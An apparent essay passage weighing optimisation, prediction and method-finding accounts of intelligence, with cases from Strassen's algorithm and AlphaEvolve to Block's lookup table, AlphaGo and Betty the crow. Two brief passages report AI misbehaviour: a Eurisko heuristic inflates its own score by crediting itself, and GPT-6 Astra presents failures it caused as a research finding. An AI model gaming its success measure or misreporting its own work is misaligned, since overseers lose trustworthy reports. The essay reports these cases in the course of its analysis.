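A defender of the optimisation account can describe Rubik's month with the cube without adding anything to the theory. Rubik was searching for a procedure instead of a position of the cube, and he preferred some procedures to others. On this view, finding methods is ordinary optimisation in which the candidates happen to be methods.

### The argument for the reduction

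According to this argument, methods form a search space because people can write any method as a program. Calling one method better than another means ranking them by some goal, such as solving more problems or taking less time. Optimisation means reaching something that ranks high in a search space, so anyone who finds a better method has optimised. Yudkowsky's formula can score how well they did, based on how few programs are at least as good as theirs.

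The argument is valid, and it implies that the method account cannot do without goals. But the conclusion may not explain much. Every novel is a string of letters, so it is true that writing a good novel means finding a good string in the space of all strings, but this doesn't explain how novelists do it.

### The same product from better methods

Matrix multiplication illustrates the difference between a result and the method that produces it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. Pietraho (2022) explains in *Fast matrix multiplication* that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices this way takes eight multiplications.

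In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 grids of numbers using seven multiplications instead of eight. Suppose the rows of the first grid are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, and those of the second are *e*, *f* and *g*, *h*. The top right entry of the product is *af* + *bh*. Strassen calculates it as *a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h*. This still takes two multiplications, but each result is also used in another entry, which saves one multiplication over all four entries.

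Saving one multiplication matters because the trick also works on large matrices. Strassen's method cuts each matrix into four blocks, treats the blocks as if they were numbers, and repeats this inside each block. The computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine, in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), that people find it hard to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best algorithm, but can take a fast algorithm for small matrices and reuse it on larger ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be halved 12 times, so the school method needs 8¹², or about 69 billion, multiplications, and Strassen's needs 7¹², or about 14 billion.

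In exact arithmetic, Strassen's algorithm and the standard method for multiplying matrices give the same product, so a measure based on the product's rarity gives them the same score. To credit Strassen with an improvement, a defender of the optimisation account has to score the program instead of the product, for instance by how few multiplications it needs.

To decide which programs are better, mathematicians usually compare their exponents, which describe how fast the work grows with the size *n* of the matrices. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) shows that the exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and in November it published another that no lower exponent is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier,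 2026) reports that the November paper also shows that any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. When *n* is 4,096, that minimum is 2²⁶, or about 67 million, which is roughly 1/200 of the number Strassen's method uses.

No known method of multiplying matrices comes near this limit at that size. Computer scientists call the algorithms that approach the best exponent "galactic" because they are faster only for matrices far larger than anyone will ever multiply. These algorithms rank above Strassen's method by exponent, but a programmer with matrices of size 4,096 would rank them last. Both rankings cover the same space of programs, so anyone who reduces finding methods to optimisation has to choose a ranking before they can say who found the better method.

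### Changing the space

A common reply to reducing method-finding to optimisation is that the hard part is often finding a new way to represent the problem. Suppose two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the other 62 squares? Searching through arrangements of dominoes takes a very long time and ends in failure. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Thinking of the colours makes the search unnecessary rather than faster.

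The history of the exponent is similar. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to about 2.3755. Researchers then refined the approach that began with their identity, and by 2026 they had reached 2.3712, a reduction of less than 0.005. OpenAI's proof started from polynomial multiplication instead and lowered the exponent by another 0.12.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) uses polynomials to build a rule for multiplying matrices, like Strassen's but much larger. Suppose one polynomial has to be multiplied by many others. Pass combines the others into differences between neighbours. When the results are shifted and added, the middle terms cancel, much as (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) leaves *a* − *c*. The sum has a run of empty places, which Pass uses for part of one more product. From *c* multiplications of slightly longer polynomials, he gets *c* +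 1 whole products and part of another. He then repeats the trick in many variables and turns the result into the rule for matrices.

A defender of the reduction can answer that the search space never changed. The set of all programs already contained every method based on polynomials, and the researchers only moved to a part of it that nobody had examined. That is correct, but a search that treats every part of the set alike is as slow as Levin search, and the representation makes the search short enough to finish.

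A program's rarity also depends on the representation. Giving short names to reusable pieces, as in Schmidhuber's search, can reduce a program's rarity from 200 bits to 40, although neither the program nor the goal has changed. The reduction comes from inventing the pieces, and a formula that scores programs within a fixed language doesn't measure that contribution.

Researchers have also proved a limit on what one representation can achieve. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that no combination of the ingredients in its version of OpenAI's October argument can give an exponent below 9/4. Before November, this left open whether another approach might do better. Someone deciding whether to keep refining an approach or abandon it needs to know about such limits, which the score of the best program found so far doesn't reveal.

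### Where the regress stops

A defender of the optimisation account can reply that inventing a representation is also optimisation, over a space of representations. But searching that space requires a method, and finding that method may require another. If each level needs another above it, neither account seems to explain how anyone starts.

In practice the levels don't need to be separate. One searcher that sometimes works on its own methods can take the place of an infinite series of searches. A program that edits programs can edit itself, because it is written in the same language. A person can use the same habits of thought to solve a puzzle and to ask why the last attempt failed.

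Effort also limits how many levels people go up. A new method is worth finding only if it saves more effort than it took to find, and a better way of finding methods usually takes even longer to save that much. Most people therefore stop after a level or two.

The chain of methods for finding methods has to begin with something that the searcher did not find. People start with brains that natural selection produced, and machines start with programs that people wrote. Even Levin search has a fixed rule for dividing time among candidate programs. So the regress does not undermine the method account, provided that the account measures what a system adds to its starting point.

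A measure of outcomes leaves out how someone finds better methods. Suppose two locksmiths each open ten safes in a day. One uses the same technique throughout, while the other spends the morning working out a better technique and opens most of her safes in the last hour. Their results today are the same, but she will open far more tomorrow. A defender of the optimisation account can give the second locksmith a higher score by including tomorrow's safes in the outcome, but that score can't be measured until tomorrow is over. Predicting it today requires describing how she searches for techniques and how her way of searching is changing. Finding methods is therefore a kind of optimisation, but a measure of results can't replace an explanation of how someone does it.

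### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat tried to build a machine with this ability in the late 1970s. His first program, AM, started with simple ideas about sets and a few hundred rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, for making new concepts out of old ones. It arrived at numbers, primes and some well-known conjectures. When it stopped producing interesting concepts, Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics as well as new concepts. He then wrote Eurisko, which could apply its heuristics to one another.

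In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of a war game in which players designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. His program, Eurisko, searched for both designs and heuristics for improving them, using simulated battles for scoring. Lenat reviewed the results in the mornings and removed ideas that seemed hopeless. Most players built a few large ships, but Eurisko won with a fleet of nearly a hundred small, slow, heavily armed ones. After the organisers changed the rules, Eurisko's fleet won again in 1982. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first victory and the program with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

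Eurisko also ran into the regress. It gave each heuristic a worth, which went up when the heuristic helped create something valuable. One heuristic rose almost to the top just by adding its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it. A searcher that can rewrite everything can also rewrite its measure of success, so somebody has to keep that measure fixed.

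In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation of AM's success that supports the point about representation. AM changed short programs in the language Lisp, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change often produced a meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and the same kind of change to one usually produced nonsense. Eurisko worked only because Lenat had found a representation in which heuristics were short too. By this explanation, much of what looked like AM's discoveries came from Lenat's choice of language.

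### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, relies less on luck to change programs. A language model reads a program and some earlier attempts, then suggests a change. A test written by people runs the new program and scores it. The system keeps the more promising programs and bases further suggestions on them.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve worked one level up, by evolving a program that searches for multiplication rules. DeepMind gave it a standard version of such a program, which gradually reduces an error, and scored each new version by how few multiplications its rules needed. One evolved program found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's rule twice takes 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a rule for such matrices that needed fewer and also worked when the entries were themselves matrices.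 On 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the new rule needs 48⁶, or about 12 billion, multiplications, 12% fewer than Strassen's.

It is hard to say which part did the finding, because the parts depended on one another. DeepMind removed them one at a time, for example by stopping the evolution or using only a smaller language model, and the results got worse each time. People chose the problem, the score and the first program. The language model supplied changes that were much better than random ones. AM had relied on Lisp for this.

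AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small but real example of a system improving its own means of search.

### A rule for learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's method of learning is a rule that determines how it changes its behaviour and predictions after each experience. Researchers had devised these rules by hand for decades. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used an automated system to find one. Many agents learned in many environments using the same rule, and the system then adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward.

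The candidates were therefore rules rather than ways of playing a game. People set the score by choosing the environments, each of which had its own rewards. But they left open what some of the agents' predictions should be about, and the most interesting novelty appeared in those predictions. Oh and colleagues found that some of them anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent would soon be about what to do.

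On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, the rule beat every rule that people had designed. Oh and colleagues report a typical score of 13.86, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. More important for the method account, the rule also worked in games that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack, so such a rule is a method rather than an answer to a single game. A rule discovered in a more varied set of 103 environments worked better still.

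In this case the regress stops with people, who designed the procedure that adjusted the rule. Researchers have since started to study these procedures too. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares different procedures for discovering such rules, because hardly anyone had done so before.

### Primitive sets

In these cases a program could calculate the score repeatedly. The search for a mathematical proof provides less feedback, because an argument that almost works may score nothing. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that came out of a proof by the language model GPT-5.4 Pro.

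A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(*n* ln *n*) for every number *n* in it, where ln is the natural logarithm. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers are large, the total can't be much more than 1. Until 2026, the lowest upper limit anyone had proved was about 1.4.

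The new proof uses a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps dividing out factors until it reaches 1. Each number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land on at most one number in a primitive set. With suitable starting points, the chance of passing through *n* is about 1/(*n* ln *n*). The chances for all the numbers in the set can't add up to more than 1, which implies the conjecture.

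The key step is choosing which factor to divide out. Much of the earlier work since 1935 in effect always divided out the largest prime factor, so 12 went to 4, then 2, then 1. In the new walk, the factor is random, with weights that number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. From 12, the walk goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the conjecture in a run without human help. Erdős and his colleagues had set the goal, and the standard was whether the proof was correct. The proof answered one question, but Alexeev and colleagues turned it into a method by describing it in terms of random walks in general. With more help from AI, they applied the method to several other problems, settling a second conjecture from 1966 and finding a shorter proof of a famous result that had taken one of them four years to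 prove. The main human contributions to that shorter proof were the downward walk and two of the supporting facts. Credit for the original proof therefore goes mostly to the machine, while credit for the method is shared.

The work was divided even more strangely in OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication. The proof showed that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist but didn't construct any. Within weeks, Pass and Shpilka had each written one out (*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, 2026). On a strict reading of the method account, the machine found no method for multiplying matrices, but it did find a new way to prove such results, which people could use to build the algorithm.

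### Whether recombination is enough

The primitive-set method was a new combination of old parts. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) often found this among the AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released in October. Xie used AI to read the proofs of 38 prominent results and look for earlier versions of their main ideas. Some of the ideas seemed entirely new. Many others were established tools in new settings, such as a 1983 theorem about maps that helped settle a question about an infinite group. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest ones in modern mathematics.

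Epoch AI has found clearer failures in research whose results are harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models suggested promising research directions but struggled to design workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still mostly reused existing ideas in research tasks, and that none of the six tested met Epoch's standard for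 its employees.

The comparison with a published technique is a little unfair, because it sets the models against a human success and ignores the human attempts that failed. The results are still good evidence that the ability is uneven. The machines' best discoveries came where a program or a proof checker could test a candidate exactly, and models did much worse where somebody had to judge whether an experiment was worth doing.

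In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) see a deeper problem. They think human intelligence does not come from mechanically recombining what came before. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity searches within an accepted set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules. In these terms, the decades of work on Coppersmith and Winograd's identity were exploratory, and the primitive-set method was combinational.

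Recombination is always enough in one sense, since every program combines the same few instructions and Strassen's method uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The disagreement is about whether a searcher can make new pieces worth reusing. Machines have made some. Xie describes a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs about the size of certain simple circuits. A later paper used the lemma to prove a similar result for a much wider class of circuits. This lemma and the learning rule that worked in unfamiliar games are evidence against the claim that machines only rearrange what people gave them. They don't show that machines can make reusable pieces in every field, and Epoch AI's results suggest that they can't yet.

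The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley objects to reducing the finding of methods to optimisation. He considers exploration the smart part of intelligence and pursuing an objective the easy part. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so a searcher who keeps only what seems closer to the goal will throw them away. Stanley recommends looking for novelty instead. Budd and Scarfe give YouTube as one example, since it began as a video dating site.

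A defender of the reduction can say that looking for novelty is also optimisation, with novelty as the goal. But novelty alone is a poor goal, since a stream of random digits is always new. In 2024, a team led by Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind defined a better one, which is that a system's outputs should be hard for an observer to predict from earlier ones, but should become easier to predict as the observer sees more of them. This rules out random digits, which never become easier to predict, and repeated patterns, which soon stop being surprising.

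This reply keeps the reduction true, but if any search counts as optimisation once someone has named a goal for it afterwards, the reduction is as empty as calling a stone a reward maximiser. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a goal has to shorten the description of what happens, as the goal of winning does for Deep Blue. The goal of building a good dating site hardly shortens the description of what YouTube's founders did, because anyone who knew only that goal would have expected them to build a better dating site.

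## Hard cases: a lookup table, an oracle, a chess engine, natural selection and a crow

People who foresee things well also tend to get what they want and to work out new ways of doing things, so the three accounts agree about most people. The accounts are easier to tell apart in cases where these abilities don't occur together, and five such cases have become standard examples. By Carnap's test of similarity, a definition should fit most of the judgements people already make about these cases. Nobody seems to have polled the public on them, so the common judgement given for each case is the one that writers usually report or assume.

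### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that fits into the hour and keeps those in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

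This machine would pass Turing's imitation game, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and people usually react the same way when they learn how it works. Block used "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The table is far too big to build. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰¹, strings of 1,000 words, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, which reduces the number to about 10²¹⁵⁰ if the judge types half the words. Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's rough estimate, which counts only meaningful sentences, was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He thought the size didn't matter, because a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every logically possible machine.

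Judged only by its output, the machine does well on all three accounts. If the programmers also recorded how likely Aunt Bertha was to give each answer, the table would predict her words as well as anything could. There are about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words, and Block guessed that about 10¹⁵ of them make sense, so a 20-word reply represents about 236 bits of optimisation even if any meaningful sentence would do. The machine also seems to find methods, since a judge who asks for a quick way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 will get one if Aunt Bertha could have worked it out.

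This case is a particular problem for Legg and Hutter, because their agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and a table is one way to write down such a rule. Block argues that a robot could have a table for all its senses too, since eyes and ears can make only a finite number of useful distinctions in a given time. In any environment, the robot would earn the same rewards as the person it imitated until its table ran out. Legg and Hutter reject resource limits in a definition, so they can't object to the table's size and have to accept that the robot is as intelligent as the person.

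Yudkowsky can object to the lookup table's size, because his definition requires efficiency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar amendment to Block, that a machine must give sensible answers without needing resources that multiply with every step. Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence was "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Block replied that the amendment concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on how a machine produces its answers. He added that if intelligence means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly shortened table might qualify.

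Block is right about the concession, but his dilemma has little force when efficiency is measured by degree. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and can sustain an hour's conversation. A lookup table that could do the same would not fit in the universe, so its efficiency is almost zero, and we don't need an exact threshold to see the difference.

A defender of the prediction account can similarly count the table's size against it, as the Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor. The table also has a much shorter description than its size suggests, because a program that could answer as Aunt Bertha does could print the whole table by working through every possible remark. Compressing the table well would therefore probably mean recreating at least the part of Aunt Bertha that answers questions.

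### Whether the intelligence belongs to the programmers

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant, but he read about the trick in a comic book. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence doesn't belong to their parents.

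The method account explains this well, since the programmers did all the working out and the machine adds nothing. But in a footnote Block considers an identical machine that arose by cosmic accident and so has no programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. So the programmers' intelligence can't be the whole reason for calling the original machine unintelligent. A defender of the method account can reply that neither machine finds a method it didn't already contain.

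Yudkowsky discussed a table of this kind while writing about consciousness in 2008. He argued that anything so improbable must have a cause, and that we should look for the mind in whatever process filled in the table. This is good advice about any table we might actually find, but it doesn't settle the case of a table that was filled in by chance and still gives sensible answers every time.

Block also describes a robot that computes the movements of every particle in your body and then does whatever you would do. He thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he calls this only arguable. His verdict is much less convincing here, because the robot would invent any new method that you would, without anyone having stored that method in it beforehand. On the method account, that makes the robot as intelligent as you are.

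### An oracle that explains nothing

Deutsch's oracle, which predicts the result of any experiment without explaining it, is a more direct test of the prediction account. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines that a visiting extraterrestrial gives us the oracle and we want to use it to build an interstellar spaceship. If we describe a design and a test flight, the oracle predicts how the flight would go. But it can't design the ship or, if it predicts an explosion, explain how to prevent one. For that we would have to understand how the ship works. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories.

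On the prediction account, nothing could be more intelligent than the oracle, because nothing could predict better. Deutsch's readers are more likely to see it as a superb instrument. He adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world. Anyone who performs an experiment gets the right result with no explanation, and nobody calls the world intelligent for that. A defender can reply that a prediction has to come before the event, whereas the world provides the result only when the event happens. But a wind tunnel shows how a wing will behave before the aircraft flies, and people don't call wind tunnels intelligent either.

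A better defence is that the oracle might contain explanations even if, as Deutsch says, it provides none. A comment on *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* describes how a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction might keep track of general theories as well as single programs. Suppose theories A and B start out equally likely. If the evidence rules out 99% of the versions of A and 99.99% of the versions of B, A becomes a hundred times as likely as B. Anyone who could read the predictor's working would learn what sort of process was producing the data, which is at least part of an explanation.

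Deutsch (2016) himself later wrote that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". He argued that any testable theory has to explain which other factors could spoil the test. If he is right, an oracle with no explanations in it is impossible, and defenders of the prediction account don't have to decide whether it would be intelligent. Imperfect predictors, such as the network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law, still pose the problem.

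Deutsch may also underestimate what the oracle could tell us. "Any experiment" includes giving a thousand engineers fifty years to design a spaceship, and the oracle would have to predict their drawings. Deutsch partly answers this by pointing out that someone must describe each experiment accurately enough for the oracle to use. Nobody could type in a full description of a thousand engineers. In principle, though, the oracle could supply designs and even explanations. These would come from the engineers whose work it predicted, much as the puns in Block's machine come from its programmers.

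On the optimisation and method accounts, the oracle alone has no intelligence, because it pursues no goal and improves nothing. Someone using it to pursue a goal would still need a good way to decide which designs to ask about.

### Chess with and without search

Deep Blue chose its moves by working through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on, then scoring the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) classes it with engines that use *minimax*, a procedure that assumes each player will choose whatever is best for them.

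Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black's two replies lead to scores of +3 and −5 for White. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply that leads to −5 after A and 0 after B, so White should play B, even though only A offers a chance of +3. If an engine has already found that B guarantees White at least 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5, without examining Black's other reply. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, lets the engine look further ahead in the same time.

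People were impressed by Deep Blue but mostly didn't think it was intelligent. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) expresses the common view of such programs, calling them "mere brute-force (albeit efficient) searchers that lack true underlying intelligence". It criticises them for hardly learning anything. Similarly, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says that engines of this kind came to be limited by the chess knowledge of the people who wrote their scoring formulas.

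In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested whether a network could play chess well without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest estimate.

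The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, so the network didn't do this by memorising positions, as Block's machine would.

Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid the word in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) because they think it "outruns the evidence". The network's rating was only 2299 against other programs, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where grandmasters earn their titles. The strongest engines still search. In April 2026, one engine rating list put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444, though ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable.

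The network seems to support the prediction account, since its designers trained it only to predict and then added a trivial rule for choosing moves. With Rubik's cube, perfect prediction and a clear goal weren't enough, because there were too many sequences to search. Stockfish had already done the searching for the network, during those 24 years of computing. The network learned to predict what a search would find, which is much more useful than predicting what each move does to the board.

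Good estimates still didn't always produce good play. When several moves all seem certain to win, nothing in the network's estimates favours the quickest, and the network carries no plan from one move to the next. In one game a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues found that their network sometimes made aimless moves in winning positions until it drew or even lost, so they used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a similar network further on puzzles alone, it got better at puzzles but worse at playing games, losing about 260 rating points.

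The optimisation account ranks these systems by their results, so it puts a strong searching engine above the network. People who find the network more intelligent than Deep Blue are judging how it plays, and they may be wrong about how it plays. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that similar networks have learned to represent good future moves internally, so the network may be looking ahead to some extent.

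Chess engines can also be ranked by efficiency. *AlphaZero*, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and didn't lose any of their 100 games. These figures overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, because it did far more arithmetic for each position. On the method account, its training matters more than its efficiency. During self-play, AlphaZero found better and better ways to judge a position, while a copy that no longer learns only uses them. Deep Blue never found any, because its programmers had done that work.

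### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which players surround territory with stones. Its 37th move in the second game broke conventions that players had followed for generations, but turned out to be strong. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. That is 13.3 bits of surprise, and a program that only imitated people would almost never have made the move.

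Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, asks whether AlphaGo has insight by the standards psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists look for the ability to work through possible actions mentally before acting, and to apply an understanding of general properties, such as weight and rigidity, in unfamiliar situations.

AlphaGo can do something like working through actions in advance. One of its networks, trained first on expert human games, suggests promising moves. The program then simulates how the game might continue, favouring moves it has rarely tried, and uses another network to help judge who is winning. After many simulations, it plays the move it has examined most often. This lets it find good moves it never saw in training.

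But AlphaGo lacks general understanding. In Tibetan Go, a player gets extra points for occupying all four corners of the board. A human player can adjust to this rule at once, but AlphaGo can't, because its networks learned only the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo doesn't have the kind of insight that animals may have. She still considers it creative, even in Boden's transformational sense, because it changed how people think about Go.

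Halina seems right that AlphaGo's huge number of simulated trials doesn't rule out insight, even though insight is supposed to come without trial and error. If imagined trials ruled it out, a crow that pictured pulling up a string before doing so wouldn't have insight either. A commenter on *What was so great about Move 37* gives a different reply to the same objection, which is that people also found their patterns by playing very many games, and still missed some.

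Move 37 was very unlikely as a prediction of what a person would play, but AlphaGo correctly predicted that it would help to win. On the optimisation account, the move was part of a powerful but narrow performance. On the method account, a single move is only an answer, but AlphaGo's play also contained things that other players could reuse, such as an opening sequence called the "giant crawl", which goes against a proverb that the second line is the route to defeat.

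### Natural selection

Natural selection made the eye, the wing and the human brain, but most people don't call it intelligent, because it has no foresight. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from its brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres. An engineer would have rerouted it, but selection can't favour a change that makes an animal worse now, even if that change would lead to a better one later.

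On the optimisation account, natural selection is an optimiser, and a broad one, since it has solved problems in flight, chemistry and navigation. Yudkowsky's complaint is that it is inefficient. In 2007 he gave the example of a new mutation that increases an animal's number of offspring by 3%. It has only about a 6% chance of surviving the early generations, when a single accident can wipe it out. If it survives, it takes about 770 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. Evolution isn't quite as slow as this suggests, because many mutations can spread at once, but a human designer can make and test a small improvement in an afternoon.

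The prediction account's implications for natural selection are less obvious. Selection changes a population by the same arithmetic that a forecaster uses to learn from evidence, though it makes no explicit forecasts. Suppose a tenth of the moths in a wood are dark, and a bird kills so many pale ones that dark moths are twice as likely to survive. About 18% of the survivors will be dark. A forecaster who gives a theory a 10% chance, then sees something that is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, should also raise her estimate to about 18%. In this sense, the mix of types in a population is a set of weighted predictions about its surroundings, and selection gives more weight to the predictions that have proved accurate.

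*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that recent results formally connect evolution with learning theory, which explains how a system can use past experience to guide future behaviour. Past evolution can change how future evolution works because it affects which variations are likely to appear.

Suppose a mutation has one chance in 1,000 of making any one leg usefully longer. If an animal's four legs vary independently, the chance that all four lengthen together is one in a trillion. If one gene controls all four, the chance is one in 1,000. In past climates that favoured animals with all long legs or all short legs, selection would also have favoured genes that made the legs change together. When the climate changes again, far fewer variations are needed before a good one appears in the population.

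This is a change of representation, and it helps for the same reason that Lisp helped Lenat's program. Natural selection therefore counts as partly intelligent on the method account, because it improves its own way of searching, although it never simulates an animal before producing it. As with all learning, the improvement helps only if future conditions resemble past ones.

The University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016) presents the work as a possible explanation of evolution's "apparently intelligent designs". The title is fair as a comparison, since most people had assumed evolution couldn't learn at all. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a process can learn and still be extremely wasteful.

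### Betty the crow

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty seemed to invent a tool. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik report in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* that they put a small bucket of meat in a vertical tube and offered two crows a straight wire and a hooked one. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket.

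Weir and colleagues then ran more trials with only a straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, while the male got it once without bending anything. She wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape or held it with her feet, then pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone bend wire into one. Her only known experience with flexible material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year before the experiment, though she had spent her early life in the wild.

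Many people took this as a clear case of animal intelligence, and it would be an especially good one for the method account, because Betty had apparently worked out how to make a tool without being shown and used the method again whenever she needed it. Most five-year-old children can't solve a version of this problem. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that most don't manage it until they are eight. Nobody concludes that Betty was more intelligent than a five-year-old, which shows how little we can learn about general intelligence from a single task.

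The discovery that wild crows bend their tools made Betty's performance less surprising. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools out of plant stems. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the stems, and one of them wedged its tools in holes and pulled them sideways, much as Betty had done. Betty may therefore have been using a routine she already had, a possibility Rutz has also raised.

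Rutz and colleagues do not claim that this is what happened. They say that Betty may have understood the task, but that a simpler explanation is available. In all but one of the trials, Betty tried the straight wire before bending it, and in later tests she sometimes bent one end and then used the other. Both details fit the simpler explanation, but trying the straight wire first could also have been sensible, because it took only a few seconds and might have worked.

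Weir and Kacelnik's *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) provides better evidence that Betty could adapt. They gave her aluminium strips, which called for different movements, and some were already bent and had to be straightened. She quickly developed new techniques, and she appropriately changed the strips that needed unbending in four trials out of five. That is hard to explain as one fixed routine, though five trials aren't many. Rutz and colleagues suggest a control that the original experiment lacked, a task that doesn't require bending the wire. A crow that bent it anyway would probably be following a habit.

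They think rooks provide a stronger case. Captive rooks have also made hooks from wire, but nobody has seen wild ones use tools to find food, so rooks are less likely to have a ready-made routine.

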